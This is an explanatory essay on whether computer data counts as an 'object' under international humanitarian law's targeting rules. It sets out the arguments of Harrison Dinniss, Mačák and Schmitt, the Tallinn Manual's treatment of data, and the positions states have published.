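# Heather Harrison Dinniss on data as a military objective

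## The targeting rules and the Tallinn Manual's view of data

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilian objects and allows attacks on military objectives. Lawyers disagree about whether computer data is an "object". Suppose that during a war, one state's cyber unit breaks into the enemy's land registry and deletes its database of land ownership. Nobody dies, the servers keep running and the building is undamaged. If the database is a civilian object, the deletion is probably an unlawful attack. If it is not an object, the main targeting rules do not apply to the deletion, even if the registry is civilian.

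Governments still disagree about cases like this one. Biggio and Kastelic (2026) considered a scenario in which an operation deletes data and disables systems without physical damage. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, they found that the legal result can differ significantly depending on how a state interprets "attack" and "data".

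In *The Nature of Objects* (2015), Heather Harrison Dinniss argued that an object need not be tangible, and that program code can therefore be a military objective. She set most stored content aside, so her argument is not mainly about databases like the land registry. She was then Senior Lecturer in International Law at the Swedish National Defence College, and had published a book, *Cyber Warfare and the Laws of War*, in 2012.

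Harrison Dinniss was arguing against a passage in the Tallinn Manual, a restatement of the law of cyber warfare that a group of experts published in 2013. In November of that year she sat on a conference panel in Jerusalem with Kubo Mačák, another critic of the passage, and Michael Schmitt, who had directed the manual. The exchange continued in the *Israel Law Review* in 2015. Mačák, in *Military Objectives 2.0*, went further than Harrison Dinniss and argued that data in general is an object because it can be altered and destroyed. Schmitt (2015) answered both in the same issue, in *The Notion of ‘Objects’ during Cyber Operations*.

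### The targeting rules

Most of the relevant rules come from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but customary law binds them to much the same targeting rules.

Article 52(1) prohibits attacks on civilian objects, which it defines as all objects that are not military objectives. A bridge that carries both commuters and tanks is "dual use" in ordinary speech, but in law it must be either a civilian object or a military objective.

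Article 52(2) supplies the test for a military objective, and an object has to meet both of its conditions:

- The object makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature (a command network), its location (a mountain pass on the enemy's route), its purpose (meaning its intended future use) or its present use.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralising the object, wholly or in part, offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time.

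On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, a case that helps illustrate the two conditions. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published that month, a centre that processes military intelligence plainly contributes to military action, while one that holds only the personnel files of park rangers does not. The analysis treats the bar for contribution as fairly low. Whether a centre is a lawful target depends much more on the military advantage of attacking it, which must be concrete and cannot rest on speculation about what the enemy might keep there. Where doubt remains about something normally in civilian use, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

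These provisions restrict attacks, which Article 49(1) defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Many hostile acts fall outside this definition. Biggio and Kastelic note that a belligerent may direct psychological operations and espionage at an enemy's civilian population, whether by cyber or other means.

An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), bars an attack if the attacker should expect incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm here means loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects. Article 57 also requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where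 circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the expected harm turns out to be excessive.

Whether data counts as an "object" therefore matters even when nobody aims at civilian data. A data centre might store army intelligence and hospital bills on neighbouring servers. The building and the servers are objects on any view, and an attacker who expects to burn the civilian servers may have to count them as civilian damage. Whether the attacker must also count the lost billing records depends on whether data is an object, which Just Security describes as contested.

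Some things, such as medical services and cultural property, have special protection, meaning rules that apply in addition to the general ban on attacking civilian objects. Parties to a conflict must "respect and protect" medical units, and that duty does not depend on the definition of an object. In Rule 71, the Tallinn Manual's experts accepted that the duty covers data integral to running a medical unit. A hospital's patient records can therefore be protected even on the narrowest reading of "object", although no comparable rule protects the land registry.

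### What the Tallinn Manual is

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, brought together the experts who wrote the manual. They took part in a personal capacity. According to a disclaimer on the centre's project page, *Tallinn Manual*, the text represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state.

The manual consists of numbered rules, which the experts adopted unanimously, and a commentary, which records their disagreements. In a 2024 essay on expert manuals for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*, Schmitt argued that the commentary carries most of the legal weight because the experts dealt with uncertainty there. He also credited the first Tallinn group with drawing attention to the two questions at issue here, what "attack" means in cyber operations and whether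 data is an object.

The manual has modest formal authority. The Statute of the International Court of Justice treats the writings of leading scholars as a subsidiary means of determining the law, and in the same essay Schmitt insisted that only states can interpret the law authoritatively. In practice the manual has had far more influence than that suggests. There was very little serious work on the subject when the experts started in 2009, and governments that later had to take a position often began from the experts' position. A majority view in the commentary is therefore worth disputing, even though it is not binding.

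### Rule 38 and the exclusion of data

Rule 37 of the 2013 edition prohibits cyber attacks on civilian objects. Rule 38 repeats the treaty's definition of a military objective and adds that computers, computer networks and cyber infrastructure may qualify. Neither rule mentions data, which the experts discussed in the commentary to Rule 38 without reaching agreement.

The majority held that data is not an object. They reasoned that data is intangible, and so falls outside both the ordinary meaning of "object" and the explanation of the word in the 1987 commentary on the Additional Protocols by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). This exclusion is broad, because the manual's glossary describes data as "the basic elements that can be processed or produced by a computer", which covers a program as well as a file of land titles.

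A minority thought that data should count as an object for the purposes of targeting. They objected that the majority's reading could leave the deletion of extremely valuable civilian datasets outside the law of armed conflict, even though that law starts from the premise that civilians enjoy general protection from the effects of hostilities. They thought the severity of the harm should matter, rather than its form.

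The majority classed this position as *lex ferenda*, the law as it ought to be, rather than *lex lata*, the law as it is. They held only that states had not yet prohibited the deletion of civilian records, which left open whether deletion could do serious harm and whether states might do well to prohibit it. Schmitt later described the majority's position in similar terms, saying that the law had not advanced that far and that nobody could definitively read the existing rules as covering data.

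### Loss of function under Rule 30

Under the majority's view, the targeting rules can also apply to some operations against data through the definition of an attack. Rule 30 defines a cyber attack as an operation that one can reasonably expect to cause injury or death to people, or damage or destruction to objects. Whether an operation is violent depends on its consequences. If someone corrupts the data that controls a dam and the released water drowns people downstream, the operation is an attack, and the objects of the attack are the people and property that the water hits.

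The hard cases are those in which a machine stops working without anything being visibly broken. The experts discussed at length whether such a loss of function is "damage", and they divided according to what the victim would have to do to recover:

| What recovery requires | The experts' views on whether there is damage |
|---|---|
| Replacing physical components | A majority said yes; some said that loss of function is never damage |
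| Reinstalling the operating system | The experts who accepted the replacement of components as damage split |
| Restoring data only | A few said yes, because the object has become unusable |

The commentary illustrates the replacement of components with a cyber operation that stops an electricity grid, where the operator has to replace the control system or vital parts of it before power returns. Most of the experts called that an attack. The majority also saw some logic in calling an operation an attack if it causes widespread disruption but no damage, such as blocking email across a whole country, but they concluded that the law does not go that far.

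The deletion of the land registry's data is hard to classify as an attack under this test, because the servers need no new parts and their operating system is intact. Only the few experts who accepted data restoration as enough might call it an attack, and even they would have to find that the servers had become unusable, but the servers still run normally without the data. Whether the registry kept a backup makes no obvious difference to this test, although it may be the most important fact for the landowners.

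### Schmitt's order of questions

In his reply, Schmitt wanted to keep the question of what an object is separate from the question of what an attack is. He approved of the method of Noam Lubell, an international lawyer who drew the same distinction and nevertheless came to a different conclusion about data. On Schmitt's approach, a lawyer who reviews a cyber operation asks, in order:

1. Is the target an object?
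2. If so, is it a military objective?
3. If not, is the operation against it an attack?

An operation is unlawful under Article 52 if it is an attack on an object that is not a military objective. An attack on a military objective may go ahead, subject to proportionality and precautions.

Most of the practical disagreement comes from whether data counts as an object. On the majority's view, the land registry database is not an object, so it can be neither a military objective nor a civilian object, and Article 52 does not protect it. A lawyer can turn instead to the servers, which are objects, but then has to show that they suffered damage in the sense of Rule 30. On the opposite view, the database is an object, and presumably a civilian one unless the army is using it, for example to choose buildings to requisition. Deleting the database destroys it, so the operation looks like an attack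 even if no machine is broken.

The Dutch military lawyers Ducheine and Gill, in *From Cyber Operations to Effects*, made the same point using the example of an airfield. A belligerent tampers with the flight control system, instead of bombing the runway, so that aircraft can neither take off nor land. They argued that if data is not an object, this is not an attack unless it has a physical consequence, such as a crash, and the rules on proportionality and precautions do not apply. An enemy airfield is a lawful target either way, but the belligerent would not have to weigh the harm to civilians who depend on the same systems. This puts the consequence a little more strongly than most of the manual's experts would have, since they would have found an attack if the airfield had to replace components to reopen.

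Article 48 of the Protocol complicates this scheme because it limits the parties' "operations", not just their attacks, to military objectives. *Military objectives*, an entry in CCDCOE's online guide to cyber law, concludes from this wording that even operations short of attack must be directed only at military objectives, though it notes that not everyone accepts the wording as customary law. Read literally, the article would protect the land registry whether or not data is an object. But it would also seem to forbid the propaganda and espionage that belligerents may lawfully direct at civilians, so the literal reading is hard to rely on.

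### The later editions

The second edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0, appeared in 2017 and extended the project to peacetime law. Rule 100 defines military objectives. In the commentary to that rule, the majority still held, after the exchange in the *Israel Law Review*, that data is intangible and so falls outside the ordinary meaning of "object". As before, they made an exception for operations against data that have physical effects or cause the targeted system to lose its function.

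A third edition is under way, again with Schmitt as director. CCDCOE launched it in 2021 as a five-year project that would take account of what states have recently said and done. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) announced that two of its scholars were working on the peaceful settlement of cyber disputes, presumably for the new edition. No third edition appears to have been published by early December 2026, so Rule 100 and its commentary remain the manual's most recent position on data.

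## Must a target be tangible? Harrison Dinniss's argument and Schmitt's reply

The Tallinn majority excluded data on two grounds, the ordinary meaning of "object" and the ICRC's 1987 commentary, and Harrison Dinniss disputed both. Her argument was mainly about code, her term for the programs that make hardware work.

She had made the core of the argument before the manual appeared. In her 2008 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, she concluded that being intangible does not put cyber targets outside the definition of a military objective. A program, database, system or virtual network could be a lawful target even if it "exists purely as lines of code", provided it met the conditions in Article 52(2). She made the same argument in her 2012 book, *Cyber Warfare and the Laws of War*. The 2015 article develops it further but applies it more narrowly, excluding most databases.

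### Things and aims in the Red Cross commentary

The ICRC's commentators wrote that the word "object" in the treaty means something "visible and tangible". According to Harrison Dinniss, they chose those adjectives to make clear that a target must be a thing rather than an aim, and were not trying to exclude code. They needed the distinction because in military speech an "objective" can be an aim, such as victory or the collapse of enemy morale.

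Mačák explained that the distinction matters because a belligerent that could lawfully target the enemy's aims could justify destroying almost any civilian building by claiming that this would neutralise one of them. He also found the word "computer" only twice in the commentary, once in a remark that a computer's memory could now hold all the law of armed conflict, and once in a passage on identity cards. Harrison Dinniss gives dates that support him. The common protocol allowing different networks to connect became standard only in 1986, and the first internet-based attack, the Morris worm, came in 1988, a year after the commentary.

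Schmitt (2015) replied that this history leaves open the possibility that code is an object but does not prove it. That seems right, since commentators who never thought about code neither excluded nor included it. Their text also helps the critics less than it first appears to, because they defined "object" first and drew the contrast with aims a few paragraphs later, when explaining "objective". Applying the contrast to the earlier passage is reasonable, but it is an inference. Mačák also quotes the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who contrasted tangible targets with victory and civilian morale. But Sassòli first stated that only "a material, tangible thing" can be a military objective, which, read literally, excludes code too.

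Schmitt added that the commentary's phrase had not been decisive for the majority. If so, their view rests mostly on the ordinary meaning of "object". Mačák observed that the experts never explained what they took that meaning to be. The manual's only footnote on it cites Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rule of treaty interpretation.

In earlier writing, Schmitt had compared destroying data without physical consequences to psychological operations. Mačák answered with the example of a bridge. Nobody can objectively establish how much morale a population has, but a bridge is intact, damaged or gone whatever anyone believes. Data resembles the bridge because a change to a file is a fact even if an attacker hides it. The malware Stuxnet, for example, went undiscovered for 13 months after it first hit organisations in Iran. The comparison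 with a bridge gives a positive reason to class data with things rather than aims, which the history of the commentary does not.

### The ordinary meaning of "object"

Under Article 31, an interpreter must give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Harrison Dinniss argued that code meets at least half of the commentary's description because it is visible. It is also a thing rather than a person. She noted that courts have held electronic records to be "tangible things" under section 215 of the United States Patriot Act. Those courts were interpreting a domestic statute on access to records, so their rulings carry little weight for Article 52, but they do show that lawyers can apply the phrase to data without absurdity.

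The point about visibility is probably weaker than the point about things and persons. A clerk can read a land title on a screen just as a programmer can read code, so visibility gives no reason to treat code differently from content-level data, the stored texts and records that Harrison Dinniss mostly set aside.

Mačák added an argument based on the Protocol's six equally authentic language versions. The English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian versions use a general word for an object, while the French and Spanish versions use *bien*, which means a good or a piece of property. French-speaking legal systems often recognise intangible *biens*, and Quebec's civil code expressly divides *biens* into corporeal and incorporeal. Mačák used the French word only to help interpret the English one, and did not suggest that the Protocol had adopted Quebec's property law.

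Schmitt replied that the commentators had considered the French word and still read it as meaning something tangible. This is a good answer to any claim that the French text plainly covers data. However, it relies on a commentary that Schmitt had just described as not decisive, and the commentators were no more likely to be thinking of software when they read the French text than when they read the English. The Vienna Convention presumes that a term has the same meaning in every authentic text, so neither version can simply override the other.

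According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, a later summary of the debate, the majority's supporters also place particular importance on what the drafters of the definition meant. Mačák accepted that the 1977 drafters could not have foreseen the role of data in war, and that his case would fail if the treaty's words had kept their 1977 meaning. He argued that their meaning had changed, relying mainly on a 2009 International Court of Justice judgment in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation rights on the San Juan River. The court held that when states use a generic term in a treaty of continuing duration, one should generally presume that they intended its meaning to evolve. It therefore read a reference to commerce in an 1858 treaty as covering the transport of tourists. "Object" is a generic term, and the Protocol has no end date.

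He gave two further reasons. The first is that international human rights bodies read treaties that protect individuals in light of present-day conditions, and the Protocol is such a treaty. The second is that courts have read other parts of the law in the Protocol this way. The Israeli Supreme Court did so in its 2006 ruling on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities.

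These authorities show that the meaning of "object" may change, but not that it has changed to include code. Mačák relied on the context to show that it has. In this part of the Protocol, an object is generally something that a belligerent might attack, and Article 52(2) refers to its "destruction, capture or neutralization". A belligerent can destroy data, so data fits this description. This test has the advantage of being based on the treaty's own words. But being destructible may be necessary for something to count as an object without being sufficient. If it is sufficient, the test covers the land registry's database as well as the software on its servers, and so goes well beyond Harrison Dinniss's claim.

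### Malware as a target

Harrison Dinniss also tested the majority's view against the example of code that is itself a weapon. Stuxnet physically damaged nearly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Wiper, malware discovered in April 2012, erased sections of hard drives at businesses and government departments connected with Iran's oil production, so their computers could not start. Weapons are a standard example of objects that contribute to military action by their nature. If a belligerent finds a copy of such malware in an enemy system and deletes it, one would expect the law to treat the malware as a military objective.

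On the majority's view it cannot be one, because it is not an object. Harrison Dinniss argued that this leaves two possibilities, neither of them acceptable:

- The malware is a civilian object, because Article 52(1) defines civilian objects as everything that is not a military objective.
- The malware falls outside the definition altogether, and the rules on attacking objects do not apply to it.

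Schmitt answered that a belligerent may target malware whether or not it is an object, because the ban covers only civilian objects. If malware is an object, it is a military objective. On the majority's view it is not an object, so it cannot be a civilian object either, because Article 52(1) gives civilian status only to objects that are not military objectives.

The second possibility remains, but it does no harm in the case of malware. Harrison Dinniss mentions Flame, which was espionage malware. Someone, presumably its creators, removed many copies by sending a command that erased every trace of the program. Few people would want the law to prohibit a belligerent from doing the same to an enemy's malware, and on the majority's view it does not.

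But the same reasoning applies to civilian code. Suppose the attacker leaves the land registry's database alone and deletes the program that clerks use to record sales. The servers still run and their operating system is intact. The majority would not count the program as an object, and most of the experts would probably not have found damage to the servers either. The deletion would then fall outside Article 52, however long the registry had to stay closed. This example supports Harrison Dinniss's argument much better than malware does, because the majority's view would remove a protection that civilians need.

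Even so, it reveals a gap in the law rather than a contradiction in the majority's reading. Whether the gap counts against that reading depends on how much weight the treaty's purpose should carry. Harrison Dinniss cites the ICRC's statement that the Protocol's object and purpose is to improve the protection of war victims. Mačák argues that purpose is especially important in a humanitarian treaty, and that an interpreter should choose whichever of two possible readings serves it better. Defenders of the majority can reply that a protective treaty still protects only what its terms cover, and that an appeal to purpose would stretch every doubtful word to its widest meaning. The purpose argument is therefore most useful to someone who already accepts, on other grounds, that "object" can include code.

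### Intangible things elsewhere in the law

Harrison Dinniss drew further support from areas where the law of armed conflict already deals with things that are hard to see or touch, such as chemical and biological weapons. The Tallinn experts accepted that using these weapons can be an attack even though they do not strike victims with physical force. She observed that poison gas may be detectable only at the molecular level, and compared the canister that holds it before release to the hardware that holds code.

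Schmitt replied that the nature of a weapon has no bearing on the nature of its target. Releasing poison gas is an attack because of what it does to people, who are tangible. Part of this reply does not apply to the canister comparison, since a belligerent can also target an enemy's stock of gas. But gas is matter, however thinly spread. Code also exists in a physical form, as electrical or magnetic states in a storage medium, so a sufficiently fine-grained test might count it as tangible. Harrison Dinniss declined to pursue the question to the atomic level. Doing so might have allowed her to argue that code is tangible, but the same argument would apply to every stored file.

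Her next example was property. In 1948 American military tribunals at Nuremberg convicted managers of the German industrial firms Krupp and IG Farben of plundering property in occupied Europe. The IG Farben tribunal held that plunder could extend beyond physical goods to acquiring shares in companies whose owners had not freely agreed to sell. The judges applied rules from 1907 without waiting for states to write new ones about intangible property.

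This precedent is useful mainly as an example of flexible interpretation. Plunder means taking property, while Article 52 concerns attacks, and a rule against taking shares does not show that anyone can attack them. The analogy works better in French, where Article 52 protects *biens*, than in English. However, Mačák notes that when the Tallinn experts discussed confiscation in occupied territory, the majority held, without citing any authority, that data is not strictly property, while a minority thought it could be.

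Harrison Dinniss's remaining example, digital cultural property, comes from the manual itself. Some of the experts were willing to extend the protection of cultural property to works that exist only in digital form. Mačák made a similar point about medical data. He called it an apparent contradiction that Rule 71 forbids making such data "the object of attack" when, on the majority's view, interfering with data alone is not an attack.

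Schmitt answered that special protection is a separate regime. The manual's commentary supports him, since under it patients' records are protected even from acts that are not attacks. This separation explains the substance of Rule 71, though the rule's wording remains awkward. It also means that special protection for some data does not prove that all data is an object. Nor does it prove that data lacks general protection, since a hospital building has both kinds.

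### The rejected shortcut

Malware could apparently be a lawful target without being called an object. The second sentence of Article 52(2) begins "In so far as objects are concerned", which implies that some military objectives are not objects. Rule 38 of the manual omits those words. One could therefore accept the majority's view that data is intangible and not an object, and still count it as a military objective.

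Harrison Dinniss and Mačák both rejected this shortcut. The phrase leaves room for combatants, who are lawful targets but not objects. Code is a thing, not a person, so it does not belong with them. Mačák acknowledged that a few military manuals seem to recognise a further category. Belgium's 1983 manual, for example, lists persons, objects and places. But he treated places as a kind of object, because several NATO states declared when the Protocol was adopted that an area of land could meet the test for objects, and no other party objected.

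Mačák also had a practical objection. The test of effective contribution and definite military advantage applies only to objects. If data is not an object, the only tests left are those for people, and a lawyer would have to ask whether a dataset had combatant status or was taking a direct part in hostilities, which is absurd. The shortcut would allow some data to be a military objective without providing a way to tell which.

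### Which paragraph comes first

Rejecting the shortcut affects the malware example because Article 52 contains two prohibitions. Paragraph 1 forbids attacks on civilian objects. Paragraph 2 begins with a broader rule: "Attacks shall be limited strictly to military objectives." The two prohibitions have the same effect for objects, but their effects can differ for anything that is neither an object nor a person.

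Schmitt's reply on malware relies on paragraph 1. If malware is not an object, it is not a civilian object, so nothing forbids a belligerent from targeting it. But a lawyer who starts from paragraph 2 has to ask whether the malware is a military objective. On the majority's view it is not, and without the shortcut it cannot become one, so any attack on it would seem unlawful. The majority can avoid this result by arguing that deleting malware is an attack only if it also damages an object or injures someone. That is consistent with Rule 30, but it makes the reply depend on the definitions of both an attack and an object, two questions that Schmitt wanted to keep separate.

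The effect of Harrison Dinniss's conclusion also depends on the starting point. Under paragraph 1, calling code an object mainly protects civilian code and gives an attacker no new permission. Under paragraph 2, it also makes enemy malware a lawful target.

Two steps in her argument hold whether one starts from paragraph 1 or paragraph 2: the commentary's phrase does not settle the status of code, and code belongs with things if the targeting rules cover it at all. The arguments from *bien*, evolving meaning and the property cases show that code can reasonably be called an object, but not that it must be. The malware example adds little if one starts from paragraph 1, and if one starts from paragraph 2, its strength depends on whether deleting code is an attack.

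## Code, content or all data: three positions and what states say

Biggio and Kastelic divide opinion on data into a restrictive view, that data is not an object, and an expansive view, that it is. They cite both Harrison Dinniss and Mačák as supporters of the expansive view. Mačák does support it, but Harrison Dinniss made that claim for only one kind of data. Including Schmitt's, there are therefore three positions, which differ most over ordinary civilian records.

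### Code and content-level data

Harrison Dinniss distinguished code, or operational-level data, from content-level data. A system can keep running without its content-level data, which consists of stored texts, records and databases. At the land registry, the program that clerks use to record sales is code, and the list of owners is content.

She had several reasons for treating code and content differently. Deleting code stops a machine from working, much as breaking it would, while deleting content destroys information but leaves the machine working. States had also reacted differently to interference with each. Finally, the law already gives special protection to some of the most sensitive records, such as medical data, so some content would still be protected even if the definition excluded it.

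The argument about harm is the strongest of these, but it fits some systems badly. A hospital's computers run normally with the wrong blood types in the database, but patients could die as a result. It can also be hard to classify a file. If an automatic signalling system reads a timetable to route trains, the timetable is a record, but the trains stop without it. Presumably the classification depends on what the data does in the particular system. The argument from state reactions had little evidence behind it in 2015, when hardly any government had said how it classified data, and France has since taken almost the opposite position.

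There is little sign that Harrison Dinniss has changed her position since her 2015 article. Introducing a lecture she gave to Dutch military lawyers, Ducheine and Gill said that in her view data as such may not be an object, but the "systems data" that operate a system are, and destroying them should count as an attack. The summary is theirs and came before she spoke, but it matches the article. Her position changed more between her 2008 thesis, which included databases among the possible targets, and the 2015 article.

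### Mačák's case for including all data

Mačák largely agreed with her analysis but argued that content should in principle count as well. He objected that her limit leaves out weapons logs and military logistics data, which he thought should be military objectives. It also leaves out stock-exchange and tax datasets, which are plainly civilian.

Mačák took an example from an extradition case that reached the House of Lords in 2008. The United States alleged that Gary McKinnon, a British hacker, had deleted logs from computers at a naval weapons station. The logs recorded the location, condition, staffing and battle readiness of navy ships. Deleting them in wartime could hamper a fleet without physically damaging anything, and Mačák expected states to accept such data as a lawful target.

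The omission probably matters less for weapons logs than for tax data. If the logs are not an object, Article 52(1) does not stop a belligerent from deleting them, as with malware, so the attacker is no worse off. But a tax database that is not an object is also unprotected by Article 52(1), and tax records have no special protection.

Under Mačák's own test, which is whether a belligerent can destroy the thing, not every intrusion is an attack. He thought that deleting or altering data would most likely count as harm, but that stealing or misusing it might not, which would leave most espionage outside the rules on attacks. He also pointed out that armed forces already talked about data as something that could be destroyed. American doctrine from 2006 defined computer network attack to include action to "destroy information resident in computers". The definition did not address the word "object",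 and the Pentagon had removed it by 2012, but it does suggest that the idea of destroying data was familiar.

One of Mačák's examples seems to fall outside the test. In April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. American share values briefly fell by $136 billion. Mačák used the case to show how much damage a cyber operation can do without touching anything physical. But the damage came from people believing the false report, not from any loss of data, so calling data an object would probably not have made the operation an attack.

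### The broadcast, the e-mail and the letter

Schmitt objected that including all data would forbid things belligerents may lawfully do. A belligerent may jam an enemy's civilian television broadcast, because jamming is not an attack. Schmitt argued that deleting the video file, which also keeps the programme off the air, should therefore not be an unlawful attack on a civilian object. In 2011 he had said much the same about deleting an "innocuous e-mail". He also noted that psychological operations can have humanitarian purposes, such as warning civilians to avoid an area where fighting is likely.

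Mačák replied by comparing the e-mail with an equally innocuous letter on paper. Targeting the letter itself would probably be unlawful, because a private letter is not a military objective, but nobody infers from this that letters are not objects. He thought a state was unlikely to mount an operation just to destroy one letter. The letter would more likely burn in an attack on a post office that enemy forces had taken over, and that attack could be lawful if the expected civilian damage was not excessive. Mačák saw no reason the same rules could not work for e-mails.

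This deals well with trivial losses but less well with the broadcast, where the file is exactly what the belligerent wants to remove. A defender of the majority could add that the comparison assumes its conclusion, because a letter is paper and therefore an object on any view.

Schmitt's later work also suggests that direct operations against civilian data are more likely than Mačák allowed. In a 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, *A Policy Approach for Addressing the “Cyber Attacks” and “Data as an Object” Debates*, he wrote that a belligerent might want to insert deepfakes into a national news broadcast to lower morale, delete tax records to make the war harder to finance, or alter transport data to cause chaos and undercut support for the war. Treating data as an object would rule out many such operations.

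These examples are a good reason to doubt that every state will accept Mačák's reading, but not all of them are comparable to jamming. A broadcast can resume when the jamming stops, whereas tax records without a backup are lost permanently, and tax records are among the data Mačák most wanted to protect. Distinguishing between interrupting a service and destroying data would keep jamming lawful. It would not fully answer Schmitt's objection, because deleting the video file would still count as destruction.

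### Four cases

The table shows how the three positions would probably treat a belligerent's deliberate deletion of each item. In each case, the deletion causes no visible physical damage and the enemy's armed forces do not use the item.

| Item deleted | Harrison Dinniss | Mačák | Schmitt and the Tallinn majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control software of a civilian power grid | Unlawful, because code is a civilian object | Unlawful, because all civilian data is a civilian object | Unlawful if the grid's loss of function counts as damage |
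| Hospital records | Unlawful, because of special protection | Unlawful, both as an attack on a civilian object and because of special protection | Unlawful, because of special protection |
| Tax database | Generally outside the ban on attacking civilian objects | Unlawful | Outside the ban, unless the deletion foreseeably harms people or physical objects |
| Propaganda video | Generally outside the ban | Probably unlawful | Outside the ban |

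Harrison Dinniss and Schmitt can reach the same result on the power grid for different reasons. She considers the software a civilian object that the attacker has destroyed, while Schmitt treats the grid's equipment as the object and asks whether it has been damaged. In his Lieber Institute post, he sided with the experts who consider a system damaged if it does not work. But if the operator only has to reinstall the software, some of the manual's experts would find no attack, while Harrison Dinniss could still find one.

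They also both exclude the tax database, she because it is content and he because it is data. Under either view, civilians lack the protection that Mačák's reading would give them.

In Mačák's view, the propaganda video could become a military objective if it contributed effectively to military action. A video that only encourages civilians to support the war probably does not meet that test. The Tallinn Manual's example of a website that passes coded messages to resistance fighters behind enemy lines more clearly meets it. The manual's experts treated the site's infrastructure as the military objective. Mačák found this counterintuitive, since a belligerent would probably knock the site offline by flooding it with traffic and leave the hardware intact.

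Biggio and Kastelic point out that even where the ban does not apply on the restrictive view, Article 57 still requires commanders to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. That duty is much less specific than a ban on deleting a tax database.

### Does missing state practice make a reading *lex ferenda*?

According to Mačák, the Tallinn majority probably classed protection for data as *lex ferenda*, the law as it ought to be, because there was no state practice or *opinio juris* (evidence that states believe the law requires it) to support it. He argued that this is the wrong standard for interpreting a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, how states have applied a treaty is only one of the things an interpreter considers. If states have not yet applied it to a new technology, the interpreter has less evidence, but that does not prove either reading wrong.

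Mačák also argued that the experts had not applied the standard consistently. They discussed whether hackers who organise entirely online can form an organised armed group, and so be a party to a civil war. Most of them agreed that a group's members need not meet in person, but they cited no state practice for this. Schmitt had also cited no practice when he argued that "acts of violence" in Article 49 should mean operations with violent consequences, which he inferred from the Protocol's other rules. Mačák agreed with Schmitt's conclusion and thought it showed that an interpretation can be convincing without practice behind it.

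Mačák seems to be right that a lack of state practice does not by itself make his reading *lex ferenda*. A defender of the majority could say that the experts were applying an accepted test, organisation, to a new kind of group, whereas Mačák wanted to change what the test for objects covers. This distinction is hard to maintain, because one could equally describe him as applying an accepted term to a new kind of thing. Removing this objection does not establish his reading, which still depends on the arguments about wording and purpose.

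Mačák argued more broadly that the law as it is and the law as it ought to be are hard to separate in international law. He pointed to the British government's legal case for intervening in Syria in August 2013, which relied on the need to relieve a humanitarian catastrophe and cited no state practice. He thought this attempt to establish a rule seemed to have failed, whereas President Truman's 1945 proclamation on the resources of the continental shelf had created new law. The difference presumably lay largely in how other states responded, which gives some support to Schmitt's emphasis on states.

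### What states have said

States have said more since 2015, though not much more about data. In their 2026 survey, Biggio and Kastelic counted 36 states that had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025, of which 32 interpreted IHL. Only 11 states had taken up the question of whether data is an object:

- Two said that it is not.
- Seven took an expansive view.
- Two said that the question needs further consideration.

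Israel and Denmark are the two states against treating data as an object. Israel's deputy attorney general said that "only tangible things can constitute objects", according to the Lieber Institute post. Denmark's military manual is slightly less absolute, stating that data "do not in general constitute an object". Biggio and Kastelic report that both states accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical objects. This is close to the Tallinn majority's position.

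Costa Rica has taken the clearest opposing position. It endorsed the view that civilian data "constitute civilian objects" and that belligerents must protect them accordingly. Biggio and Kastelic report that in its 2023 statement Costa Rica gave medical, bank, social security, tax and corporate data as examples and described such data as critical to a digital society. Austria and Colombia hold that data, as civilian objects, keep their protection unless they become military objectives. These positions are close to Mačák's.

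In 2019 France's defence ministry stated that the principle of distinction protects content data, such as bank and medical records, because society now depends so heavily on digital systems. In a Lieber Institute post, Schmitt interprets this as leaving out process data, the data that systems need to function. On that interpretation, France's position is roughly the reverse of Harrison Dinniss's, which protects process data but not content.

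The practical gap is smaller than it appears, because France defines attack broadly. It counts an operation as an attack if equipment permanently stops providing its service, or stops temporarily and needs repair, new parts or reinstalled network software. Deleting a power grid's control software would therefore often be an attack on the equipment, whether or not France considers the software an object. Still, France's statement is evidence against any suggestion that states care about interference with code but not about the loss of records.

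Germany addressed data through the definition of attack. It stated in 2021 that an operation can be an attack if it harms information that a system stores, processes or transmits, even without physical damage comparable to that from conventional weapons. It added that merely entering a foreign network and copying data is not an attack. This definition protects data in much the same way as calling it an object would, though it does not use that term for data. Biggio and Kastelic include Germany among the states that treat data as an object.

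The seven-to-two split is some evidence that opinion is moving away from the Tallinn majority, but not strong evidence of a settled rule, since more than two-thirds of the states with published positions have not addressed the question. The seven also do not share one theory, as France and Costa Rica show. More states have taken a position on the meaning of "attack", with 12 favouring an expansive view and six a restrictive one. Software that keeps equipment running may therefore be better protected by states' positions on attacks than by their positions on data.

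The ICRC's view is more cautious than its place on the expansive side suggests. In a 2019 position paper for United Nations discussions, the ICRC described the status of civilian data as unresolved. Biggio and Kastelic still use that paper in 2026 to represent its view. The ICRC argued that leaving essential civilian data without the protection given to civilian objects would create "an important protection gap". Its examples of such data include medical records, tax records, bank accounts and election lists. The argument rests on the treaty's purpose and covers only essential data. It gives little support to a line between code and content, since nearly all the examples are content.

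### Schmitt's policy proposals

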